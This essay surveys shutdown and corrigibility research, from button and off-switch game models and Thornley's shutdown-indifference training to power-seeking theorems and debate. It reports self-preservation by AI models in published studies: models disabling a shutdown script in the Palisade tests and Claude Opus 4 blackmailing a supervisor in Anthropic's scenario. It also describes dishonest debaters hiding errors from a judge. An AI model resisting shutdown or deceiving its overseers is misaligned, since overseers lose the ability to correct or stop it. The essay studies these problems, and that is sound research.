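Formal work on whether an agent would let people switch it off has come closer to real systems than the research on self-predicting agents has, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley has turned some of this work into a method for training language models. The worry is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Omohundro made this argument informally in a 2008 essay, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later shortened it to the remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

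### A button and two utility functions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called for *corrigible* agents, which tolerate or help with attempts to correct them or turn them off, and do not manipulate or deceive their programmers. Such agents also repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage, and build only successors that people can also correct.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) simplifies the problem of making an AI accept correction by considering an agent with a shutdown button, and looks for a utility function with five properties. The agent should shut down when the programmers press the button, should not prevent them from pressing it, and should not cause them to press it. Any machines it builds should obey the button too. When the button has not been pressed, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

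Suppose an agent running a factory earns 100 points if it keeps working. There is a 50% chance that the programmers will press its shutdown button, and the agent loses 1 point if it jams the button. If shutting down on command earns nothing, leaving the button alone is worth 50 points on average and jamming it is worth 99, so the agent jams it. If shutting down earns 200, leaving the button alone is worth 150 on average and pressing it is worth 200, so the agent presses it. In that second case, an agent that can't reach the button might do harm to make the programmers press it.

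A shutdown reward close to 100 removes both incentives, but the right reward depends on how much the agent expects to gain by continuing to work. If the agent wins a lottery that makes continued work worth 1,000 points, it again has a reason to jam the button.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a way to keep the two sides balanced. Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves, and an AI that is indifferent to whether the explosives go off. In the 2015 version, an agent that sees someone press the button receives its shutdown utility plus a correction that depends on its earlier action *a*:

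*f*(*a*) = E[normal utility | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown utility | press, *a*].

The agent then expects the same total utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent shuts down on command and will not give up even a tiny amount of utility to change the chance of a press. They also proved that, until it sees someone press the button, it acts as if it were certain that nobody would.

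That certainty leaves the agent with no incentive to make the things it builds respond to the button. Suppose the factory agent designs heavy machinery, and making it stop when someone presses the button would reduce normal utility by 1 point. If the machinery kept running after a press, the shutdown utility would be minus a million. The correction cancels this loss exactly, so the agent expects 100 points without the safety feature and 99 with it, and leaves the feature out.

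The correction also rewards the agent for pressing its own button after bad luck. In an example from the paper, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so normal operation is worth 10 points, and the correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore expects 10 points with the arm, so it builds it. A more dangerous agent without access to its button could commit to doing damage whenever its luck was bad, so that the programmers would press the button.

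Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem, but found the machinery problem harder. They had shown that one design fails, but had not proved that every design must. In 2019 Koen Holtman constructed a different ideal agent and proved that, under certain conditions, it meets six requirements, five of them from the 2015 paper.

### The off-switch game

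*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to serve a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. The robot is considering an action that might help or harm the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

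Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 6 if the person always judges correctly, because they will block the action whenever it would do harm. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better as long as the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot treats a press of the off switch as information about its goal, which a power cut caused by lightning would not provide.

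The argument weakens when people make mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability *q*, waiting in this example is worth 10*q* − 4, which beats acting at once only if *q* is above 60%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should wait only for a person who is right more than 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived an exact condition for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting is

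σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*,

where *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and *s* measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value. A confident robot with an unreliable supervisor therefore has no reason to wait. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the robot may avoid shutdown even when its supervisor is rational and wants the same outcome, if the two see different parts of the situation.

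MIRI's main objection is that uncertainty makes an agent correctable only if what people really want is among the possibilities it considers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It might consult people about the colour, but it would not treat their horror at the paperclips as a reason to stop. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point in 2015 about an agent whose goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

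A language model has no explicit list of possible human preferences with a probability for each, so the off-switch game does not translate directly into a training method. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) complain in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that many proposals for shutdown are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on existing agents. The off-switch game is not among the three proposals they name as having experimental support.

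### Thornley's theorems

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. The first assumes that an agent has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from later choices, and cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

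Another of the theorems shows that more patient agents will give up more to control the button. Suppose an agent earns 1 point at every step while it runs. If it values each step at 90% of the one before, running forever is worth 10 points now. At 99%, running forever is worth 100 points, so the agent would give up to ten times as many points to avoid being shut down immediately. Developers who want agents to carry out long projects therefore have a specific reason to worry about shutdown.

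In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that hears an urgent order to stop learns that carrying on may be disastrous, and if it cares about people's wishes, it also has a reason to obey. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a forecast of how agents will behave. But the objection depends on the agent caring about people and taking their judgement seriously, and Thornley wants a safeguard for agents that don't.

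Thornley's solution drops an assumption that the theorems share, that preferences are *complete*. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or values them exactly equally, in which case any small bonus to one settles the choice. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician will usually still be torn if the law firm adds $100 to its offer. An agent with incomplete preferences of this kind about running for longer would not need the constant rebalancing that Armstrong's indifferent agent needs.

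### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent would choose at random between a short run and a long one, but would do as well as it could within whichever it chose. Thornley proved that, with some further conditions, an agent of this kind facing uncertain outcomes ignores its own effect on how long it will run.

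Suppose an agent has an even chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 2, or a late one, with a score of 10. It can give up 1 point to raise the chance of the late shutdown to 90%. An ordinary maximizer would do this because its expected score would rise from 6 to 8.2. Thornley's agent compares scores only between outcomes with the same shutdown time. Giving up the point would lower its score from 2 to 1 for an early shutdown and from 10 to 9 for a late one, so it refuses.

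The training method puts the agent in the same situation many times without letting it remember its earlier choices. In a maze with coins, the reward for picking up a coin of value *c* in round *i* is

λ<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*.

Here *k* is the number of possible run lengths, *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long run in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth, the best long run earns 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.81 and the best short run earns 0.9<sup>−2</sup>, about 1.23. An agent that can't remember its choices can't deliberately alternate between lengths, so it does best by choosing one at random each time, with equal probability. Thornley and co-authors proved that every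 policy that maximizes this reward picks each length equally often and collects as much as possible within it.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) tested the reward on simple agents in a single maze. Cullen, Thornley and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 small mazes and tested them on 200 new ones. Each maze had a button that delayed shutdown. On a scale from 0 (always choosing the same run length) to 1 (choosing evenly between lengths), networks trained with Thornley's reward scored about 0.75, and ordinary ones scored 0. The team was surprised that the new reward also increased how much the networks collected within each run length, by 11% with one training algorithm and 18% with another, perhaps because the randomness prevented overfitting.

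They also trained a small language model and gave it the option of influencing a human overseer to delay shutdown. The model did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after training with Thornley's reward. The 47% result is weak evidence by itself, because the prompts offered two options, and a model that had only learned to choose at random would influence the overseer about half the time.

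The latest experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* address this problem. The team trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written scenarios with fixed outcomes. They then tested the models on 500 gambles like the one above, in which trying to delay shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for each length. Qwen's average probability of trying to delay shutdown fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%. If training had only made the models more random, both figures would have moved towards 50%. Trying to delay shutdown was Qwen's most likely choice in 59% of the scenarios before training and in fewer than 1% afterward.

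In further tests, when delaying shutdown improved the score for every length, Qwen usually chose to delay, as the theory implies it should. Llama had become reluctant to delay even then, so it had learned a cruder rule than Thornley's.

This is the most direct case so far in agent foundations of an idealized model leading to a training procedure. Thornley derived the rule and predicted that training on fixed outcomes would carry over to gambles, and the experiment partly confirmed the prediction. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought of this reward without the theory, since they would ordinarily punish a model for resisting shutdown. But the models only picked from lists of options in short texts, and 30% is still a high rate. No major developer appears to have adopted the method.

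Thorstad thinks Thornley's agent gives up too much usefulness. In one of Thorstad's mazes, pressing the button gives the agent time to collect two coins instead of one, but it still presses the button only half the time. The loss can grow without limit as the extra time becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss. An off switch is meant to let people decide how long the agent runs, and the objection matters less if they do.

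The machinery problem from 2015 also remains. When asked online about agents that create other agents, one of the researchers conceded that the training does not guarantee that agents won't do this, because creating helpers could be worthwhile for every run length. The researcher argued that exact copies would share the original's lack of preference, and that the agent would not go to extra effort to hide what it was doing, so people could probably notice and intervene.

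### Keeping options open

Other theorists asked how many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They defined an agent's *power* in a situation as roughly the reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

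A small decision problem shows how the proof works. An agent can go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, where it can settle permanently in room A or room B. It cares only about the reward in the state where it ends up. If each of the three rewards is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's average reward is 1/2 if it goes left and 2/3 if it goes right, because on the right it can pick the better of two rooms.

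If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping its rewards for shutdown and room A gives a function that makes room A best, and swapping those for shutdown and room B gives one that makes room B best. So for every reward function that makes going left optimal, two make going right optimal. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be optimal for only 1% of reward functions. The argument does not depend on machines having a survival instinct.

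But the theorem is based on counting reward functions, and developers don't choose them at random. An agent whose reward is 1 for shutting down and 0 for everything else will shut down immediately, however many rooms there are. Turner and colleagues presented their result as a first step and left later work to extend it from optimal policies to trained ones.

In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the agent need not be optimal. A similar result holds for any decision procedure that is *retargetable*, which roughly means that rearranging its goals redirects its choices often enough. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers nearly optimal policies. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. They assume that the agent is equally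 likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, and use the swapping argument to show that it will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad challenges that assumption with the example of an unattended albino snake. Most people have never seen one, but they know not to steal it because they have learned about theft in general. If every reward function that fitted their experience were equally likely, they would be no more likely to leave the snake than to steal it. Trained networks also generalize, imperfectly, from familiar cases to new ones, so an agent that has learned to obey shutdown requests in many situations will probably obey them in some new ones.

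Turner's 2022 essay argues that training rarely produces agents that aim at reward. If so, the theorem reveals little about trained networks, because it is about agents that maximize reward. Turner has since objected to people citing the theorem as evidence that real AI systems will seek power.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random. He found that rational agents with random desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. He did not find the general tendency towards acquiring resources or self-improvement that the usual story claims, and he concluded that the tendencies he found give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that knowing what an agent would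 do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with the values it has.

These criticisms seem right if the theorems are read as forecasts. The theorems still support the more modest claim that developers can't count on an agent accepting shutdown unless something in its training makes it do so. Omohundro's essay already implied this, but the theorems show more clearly how much the conclusion depends on the distribution of goals.

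### Shutdown tests on language models

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would let a script shut them down. The researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

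Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown mattered more than the maths, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they said that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were unclear. When they told three models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance to shutdown disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown would wipe the model so that a more capable one could replace it. That explanation should have made a model trying to preserve itself resist more.

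Their result is good evidence against a survival instinct, but the theory doesn't assume one. Russell's robot avoids shutdown only because it couldn't deliver the coffee if it were switched off, and a model that disables a script to finish its maths problems is doing much the same thing. The results differ from the theory because a clear instruction easily stopped most of the models from doing this. An agent whose only goal was to finish the maths would have ignored the instruction, so these models must have learned to give some weight to what people want. Grok 4's results are harder to explain as confusion, but they came from one model on one harmless task.

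In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Because the researchers had arranged the scenario to make blackmail an obvious option, the result is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

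In one variation of the study, the researchers told models that their replacement would pursue the same goals, and many of them still resorted to blackmail. The theorems do not explain this result well, because an ideal agent that cares only about its goal has no reason to resist an equally capable successor that shares it. The models may instead have been imitating how people and fictional machines behave when threatened, which no theorem about reward functions covers.

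*ShutdownMod* (2026), which Thornley co-wrote, aims to remove the ambiguity. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and gives the agent a way to check the request's digital signature, so the possibility that the request is fake no longer excuses an agent that carries on. The paper also analyses the reasons agents give for carrying on, such as putting the task first, and how easily agents could recognize that they were being tested.

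### Where the tests came from

The theorems came before the observations, but so did Omohundro's essay and a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing talked about keeping machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Someone who knew only the informal argument, such as Russell's remark about coffee, could have designed the Palisade and Anthropic tests, and neither test measures a quantity that appears in a theorem. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which measures how often language-model agents pursue such intermediate goals, cites both Thornley and the Palisade study, but a citation alone does not show that the theorems were used.

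Thornley's gambles are different because the experimenters built their test around a distinction that came from the theory, between the expected score and the score for each run length. A tester guided only by common sense would look for models that resist shutdown and would have no reason to separate the two scores. The formal work therefore seems to have affected how a few researchers train and test models, while the informal argument was enough to start the broader effort.

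The concept of corrigibility has spread much further than the mathematics, and has attracted more outside interest than the rest of MIRI's agenda. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than break the rules to finish it. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

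Microsoft could have written such a rule without agent foundations research, since most people who build a powerful machine want to be able to turn it off. A rule that matched the 2015 paper's less obvious requirements would be better evidence of influence, especially the requirements that an agent not provoke its own shutdown and that it build only machines people can also stop. Developers increasingly let AI agents start and direct other agents, so the example of the factory agent that builds machinery without a stop button now describes a practical problem.

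## The dispute with prosaic alignment researchers

Some of the strongest critics of agent foundations are alignment researchers. Most of them favour *prosaic alignment*, which assumes that developers will build advanced AI with methods like today's machine learning and looks for ways to make such systems safe. These critics argue that the theorems of agent foundations describe machines very unlike the ones people build, and that theorists would learn more from existing systems. They rarely claim that the theorems are wrong.

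### Open Philanthropy's reviews

In 2016, before deciding how much money to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of five results that MIRI considered among its best recent work. Four were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and the other was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. The reviewers included four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

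The advisers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" and thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced about as much in one to three years. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a proof checker can reason about itself. Its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it.

The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that time has passed and deep learning dominates the field, so the advisers' doubts look well founded.

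Their judgement of quality is harder to rely on. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, even if it had made progress. Logical induction was one of the five results, but MIRI had not yet written it up, so no outside academic reviewed it. A year later, logical induction earned MIRI high praise and a much larger grant. In a later online discussion, one participant objected that all four advisers either came from machine learning or favoured it as a route to alignment. But one of them, Paul Christiano, had written papers with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic of the four.

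Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead, partly because it thought its own assessment might be wrong. When it made a larger grant in 2017, it reported that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical.

### Dewey's estimate

Daniel Dewey, who led the foundation's work on technical AI safety, explained the doubts at length in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He looked for cases where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or design a system without the problem. He found none, and the nearest thing to an example was that two accomplished machine learning researchers called AIXI a useful source of inspiration.

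Dewey gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. Dewey lowered the estimate to about 10% after accounting for alternatives, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Dewey still wanted MIRI's work to continue at roughly its existing size, because other funders were likely to neglect it.

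Nate Soares of MIRI replied in the comments that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as tree search and a preference for simple hypotheses, so people who knew those ideas gained little from it. He considered Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents. This answers a slightly different question, because Soares offered concepts when Dewey had asked for predictions and designs.

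Soares also said that MIRI was worried about early choices that look minor and are hard to undo, and denied that it wanted software without bugs. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length. A program that misses the zero continues into whatever comes next in memory, and attackers were still exploiting this decades later. The example shows how much an early choice can matter, but it is weak support for theoretical work, because the theory of computation was already more than 30 years old when C was designed and did not prevent the mistake.

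Someone in the same discussion suggested a fair test, which was to see whether a theory of logical uncertainty could reveal how a program like AlphaGo might fail. Such a theory might apply because AlphaGo estimates who will win from positions it has no time to work out. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a serious failure in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, but they found it by experiment. They trained an opponent to exploit KataGo until the opponent won more than 97% of their games.

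### Christiano's case for known methods

Christiano had made the case for prosaic alignment in 2016. He argued that developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance at more than 10%. In that case, alignment researchers would learn little from waiting, because they already knew roughly what the system would be like. If developers needed new ideas, they would probably still use many of the old techniques, so earlier safety work would remain useful.

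He argued that it was not too early to start, even if the right approach depends entirely on which design developers eventually choose. If the most likely design has a one in four probability, a researcher who works on that design has a one in four chance of doing useful work. Knowing the design in advance would make the research at most four times as productive, which he considered a poor reason to wait.

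Some people at MIRI thought that nobody could align a system built this way, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, since this means ruling out everything anyone might try. He also argued that if the problem was hopeless, strong evidence of that would be valuable, because it might persuade developers to build AI differently or to cooperate on slowing down.

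In the comments on Dewey's essay, Christiano added that moving to ideal reasoners does not remove the main difficulty, because Solomonoff induction and logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. A hypothesis can fit all the data so far and still fail disastrously in a new situation, whether a theorist defined it or a training algorithm found it. Another participant answered that a flawed ideal is the wrong ideal and theorists should look for a better one.

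Christiano's point seems stronger, because the proposed remedies work in both settings. One remedy is to act only when several models of the situation agree. Michael Cohen and colleagues later used a similar rule in their pessimistic imitator, an idealized model. But if theorists and experimenters face the same problem, it is usually easier to study with a program that someone can run.

### Four arguments for agent foundations

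Defenders of agent foundations have sometimes disagreed about what the research is for. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the defenders' claims into four arguments and collected the objections to each.

| Argument | What the research would provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insights that help with safety | It might also help people build more powerful AI |
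| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, without which alignment is hopeless | Work on real systems also clarifies concepts, and a rough theory may not help enough |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory may be too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | The same objections apply, and the aim is more ambitious |

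Precise specification requires only one safe agent that people understand, whereas prediction has to cover every agent anyone might build. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who argued for prediction, although critics often seem to have it in mind. John Wentworth, who is outside MIRI, does argue for it, and Cole Wyeth similarly hopes to forecast how very capable agents will behave.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that theories of rationality will always be too imprecise to build on. A rough theory can give direct advice, but deriving a second theory from it, and then a safety method from the second, adds new errors at each step. Most of the failed transfers in the earlier cases follow this pattern. The theorem about AIXI is exact, the claim that trained agents resemble AIXI is loose, and any safety measure has to rely on both.

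All the arguments except incidental utility also depend on the premise that safety research on machine learning will probably fail, which is unrelated to ideal agents. Somebody could accept everything the theorists say about rationality and still reject their priorities by disputing this premise. Dewey suspected that much of the disagreement with MIRI was about how well the alternatives would work.

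In 2023 David Manheim published a defence of the field that did not rely on this premise. He argued that theory and experiment can support each other, that advanced AI might take longer than many people expect, and that methods that work on human-level AI may fail on far more capable systems. He also thought the two approaches competed little for resources, because money was not especially scarce and not everyone suited to the mathematics would be equally good at machine learning. His most important claim was that theorists had identified many of the problems that machine learning researchers now study.

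When readers asked for examples, Manheim named deception and *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. One reader objected that the early work on these problems was not mathematical. Manheim replied that the reader was defining "mathematical" too narrowly, and that he was happy to call the work "foundational conceptual research" instead. This is a large concession, because if careful informal thinking identified the problems, they are not evidence that anyone needed the formal models.

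### Altair on experiments

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, makes a bolder claim than Manheim. In *Agent foundations* (2025), he says experiments have no bearing on the questions he is trying to answer. He wants to understand powerful agents, which do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. Existing models do not display what he wants to study. He thinks people already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it, much as a mathematician already has the axioms that settle a conjecture. His example is Turing, who worked out the theory of computation without running experiments.

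In a long comment below the essay, a reader disputes nearly all of this. People are intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and anyone can easily query a language model. The commenter asks why anyone should trust a theory about the first dangerous AI if it explains nothing about either. The commenter also thinks that how far any real system behaves like an agent is an open empirical question, and one central to the field. Researchers remember Turing because he succeeded in formalizing computation, but computation may be a rare case of a familiar idea with a neat formal definition.

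Another reader defended Altair with examples such as Einstein's thought experiments, Galileo's work on motion and Landauer's limit on the energy computing requires. This reader pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic accepted that thinking can produce good theories, but replied that scientists learned which ones to keep by testing them.

Altair's own examples favour the critic. He mentions nuclear physicists, who got their first chain reactions and explosions mostly right. But Enrico Fermi's team built and measured more than two dozen smaller piles of uranium and graphite before the first reactor ran in 1942. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. They understood the physics well, but they had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little, so their model left out an important reaction.

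Altair is right that an experiment on a weak system can mislead people about a strong one. But a theory of agents should imply something about moderately capable ones, and checking those implications taklittle effort. For example, Elliott Thornley's theory was about agents much more capable than Qwen and Llama, but his gambles tested a prediction that small models could have contradicted.

### What MIRI and its funders did

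MIRI tried other approaches before it gave up technical research as its main work. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, focused on machine learning. In 2017 it began a largely private search for a way to build AI that would be easier to understand than neural networks. In late 2020 it reported that this search, which was separate from the research on logical induction and embedded agents, had "largely failed".

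At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim is now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. MIRI explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about governments. Later that year a member of its communications team told Roko online that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

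MIRI said it reduced its own technical research because it doubts that the alignment field as a whole can make progress quickly enough. This reason is broader than a loss of confidence in agent foundations, though critics could take the decision as the founders' own verdict on that work. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and thought that people should find ways to increase human intelligence before attempting alignment at all. MIRI had not become any more hopeful about its critics' methods. It acted on the belief that the problem is too hard for now, although neither side had produced the strong evidence of this that Christiano asked for in 2016.

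Most of the money and people went to work other than idealized formal models. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and that language models and the inner workings of networks were among the largest research areas. These figures show what funders and researchers preferred, but they are weak evidence about which research is right. A small field also has fewer chances to produce a success.

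In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a new source of money for theoretical research. The fund began with £15 million and supports experiments as well as work in computational complexity, game theory and learning theory. Many results in these established academic fields concern reasoners with limited time or data, so funding them is not an endorsement of analyzing reasoners with unlimited resources.

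### Ngo's argument for combining the two

Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before turning to agent foundations, which he had dismissed for years. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), he argued that the usual division leaves out a promising option, in which a company could build a neural network in the ordinary way and researchers could then use a theory of agents to align it.

In Ngo's view, both Christiano and MIRI treated a deeper understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building a new kind of AI from scratch. Ngo traces this oversight partly to the phrase "prosaic AI alignment". Christiano meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but people can also read the phrase as prosaic methods of aligning AI. If Ngo is right, MIRI could have been wrong about how people would build AGI and still right that aligning it requires new theory.

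Two earlier cases suggest that the combination is possible. MONA trained a Gemini model and used a theory of incentives to analyse the training, and Thornley's team trained ordinary language models with a reward derived from a theory of preferences. However, neither result depends on an agent with unlimited computing power, and Ngo does not describe a method of his own. One commenter suggested that intelligence is too complicated for theories as simple as those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. That is true, but it does not help anyone tell in advance which complicated subjects have a simple theory.

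Ngo also thinks prosaic alignment has a much worse record than its popularity suggests. Its best-known product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI found that its raters preferred a model trained this way to one with more than 100 times as many weights. The method helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, and ChatGPT drew billions of dollars into AI development. Ngo therefore thinks the work contributed to the race that alignment researchers had hoped to slow. Christiano disagrees, and thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations.

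This dispute makes the two sides harder to compare. Developers use the results of prosaic alignment far more than those of idealized formal models, but they had commercial reasons to adopt human feedback, so its wide use does not show how much it reduced the danger. Ngo does believe that Christiano's forecast has come true, in that AI has come much closer to AGI without any fundamental discovery about intelligence.

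### Debate between unlimited debaters

Some prosaic research also began with an idealized model. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then connected with OpenAI, proposed *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person decides which made the better case, and the winner gets the reward. The three researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that a person could judge answers too difficult for them to check alone.

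In their theoretical argument, the judge is a program with limited time instead of a person, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. For example, the question might be whether White can force a win in a board game that always ends within a modest number of moves. Searching the whole tree, as Shannon's chess player does, would take the judge far too long, but it can have one debater play White and the other Black. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the answer is yes, so the judge only has to follow the rules and see who won.

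Such a judge can settle the class of questions that complexity theorists call PSPACE. This class includes every question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took an enormous amount of time. With a single adviser who supplies one written proof, the judge can settle only the questions in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class.

Beth Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI found a serious flaw in the model when they organized debates between people, many of them about physics problems. In 2020 they described it as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater could present a long argument in which every step looked plausible. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, so some step had to be wrong, but could not find which one. To the judge, this looked much like a sound argument that the opponent refused to accept.

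For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor in a first range, none in a second range, and so on. At least one of these statements is false, but identifying it could require factoring the number, which may be impossible in practice. The original model could not have revealed this problem because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the factor at once.

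In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a repair called *prover-estimator debate*. The prover breaks a claim into steps, and the estimator gives each step a probability. The prover then chooses one step and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

An honest estimator no longer has to find the error. If one of 100 plausible steps is wrong, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99%. If the prover also cannot tell which step is wrong, it cannot show that any particular estimate is off. The small doubts also add up, and if the steps were independent, the chance that all 100 were true would be only about 37%.

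Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as the argument is *stable*, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities of the steps do not change the conclusion. This condition excludes some sound arguments, since a correct proof with 100 essential steps would raise the same doubts as the false one. It is unclear how many questions that matter for safety have stable arguments. The theorem also assumes that the judge is reliable on the simplest steps and that training finds the strategies the theory describes.

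Debate is one approach to *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI on tasks too hard for people to check. Ngo calls it the only such approach with substantial theoretical results, but he doesn't consider any of them a major insight. He thinks the closest is the idea of letting debaters cross-examine each other.

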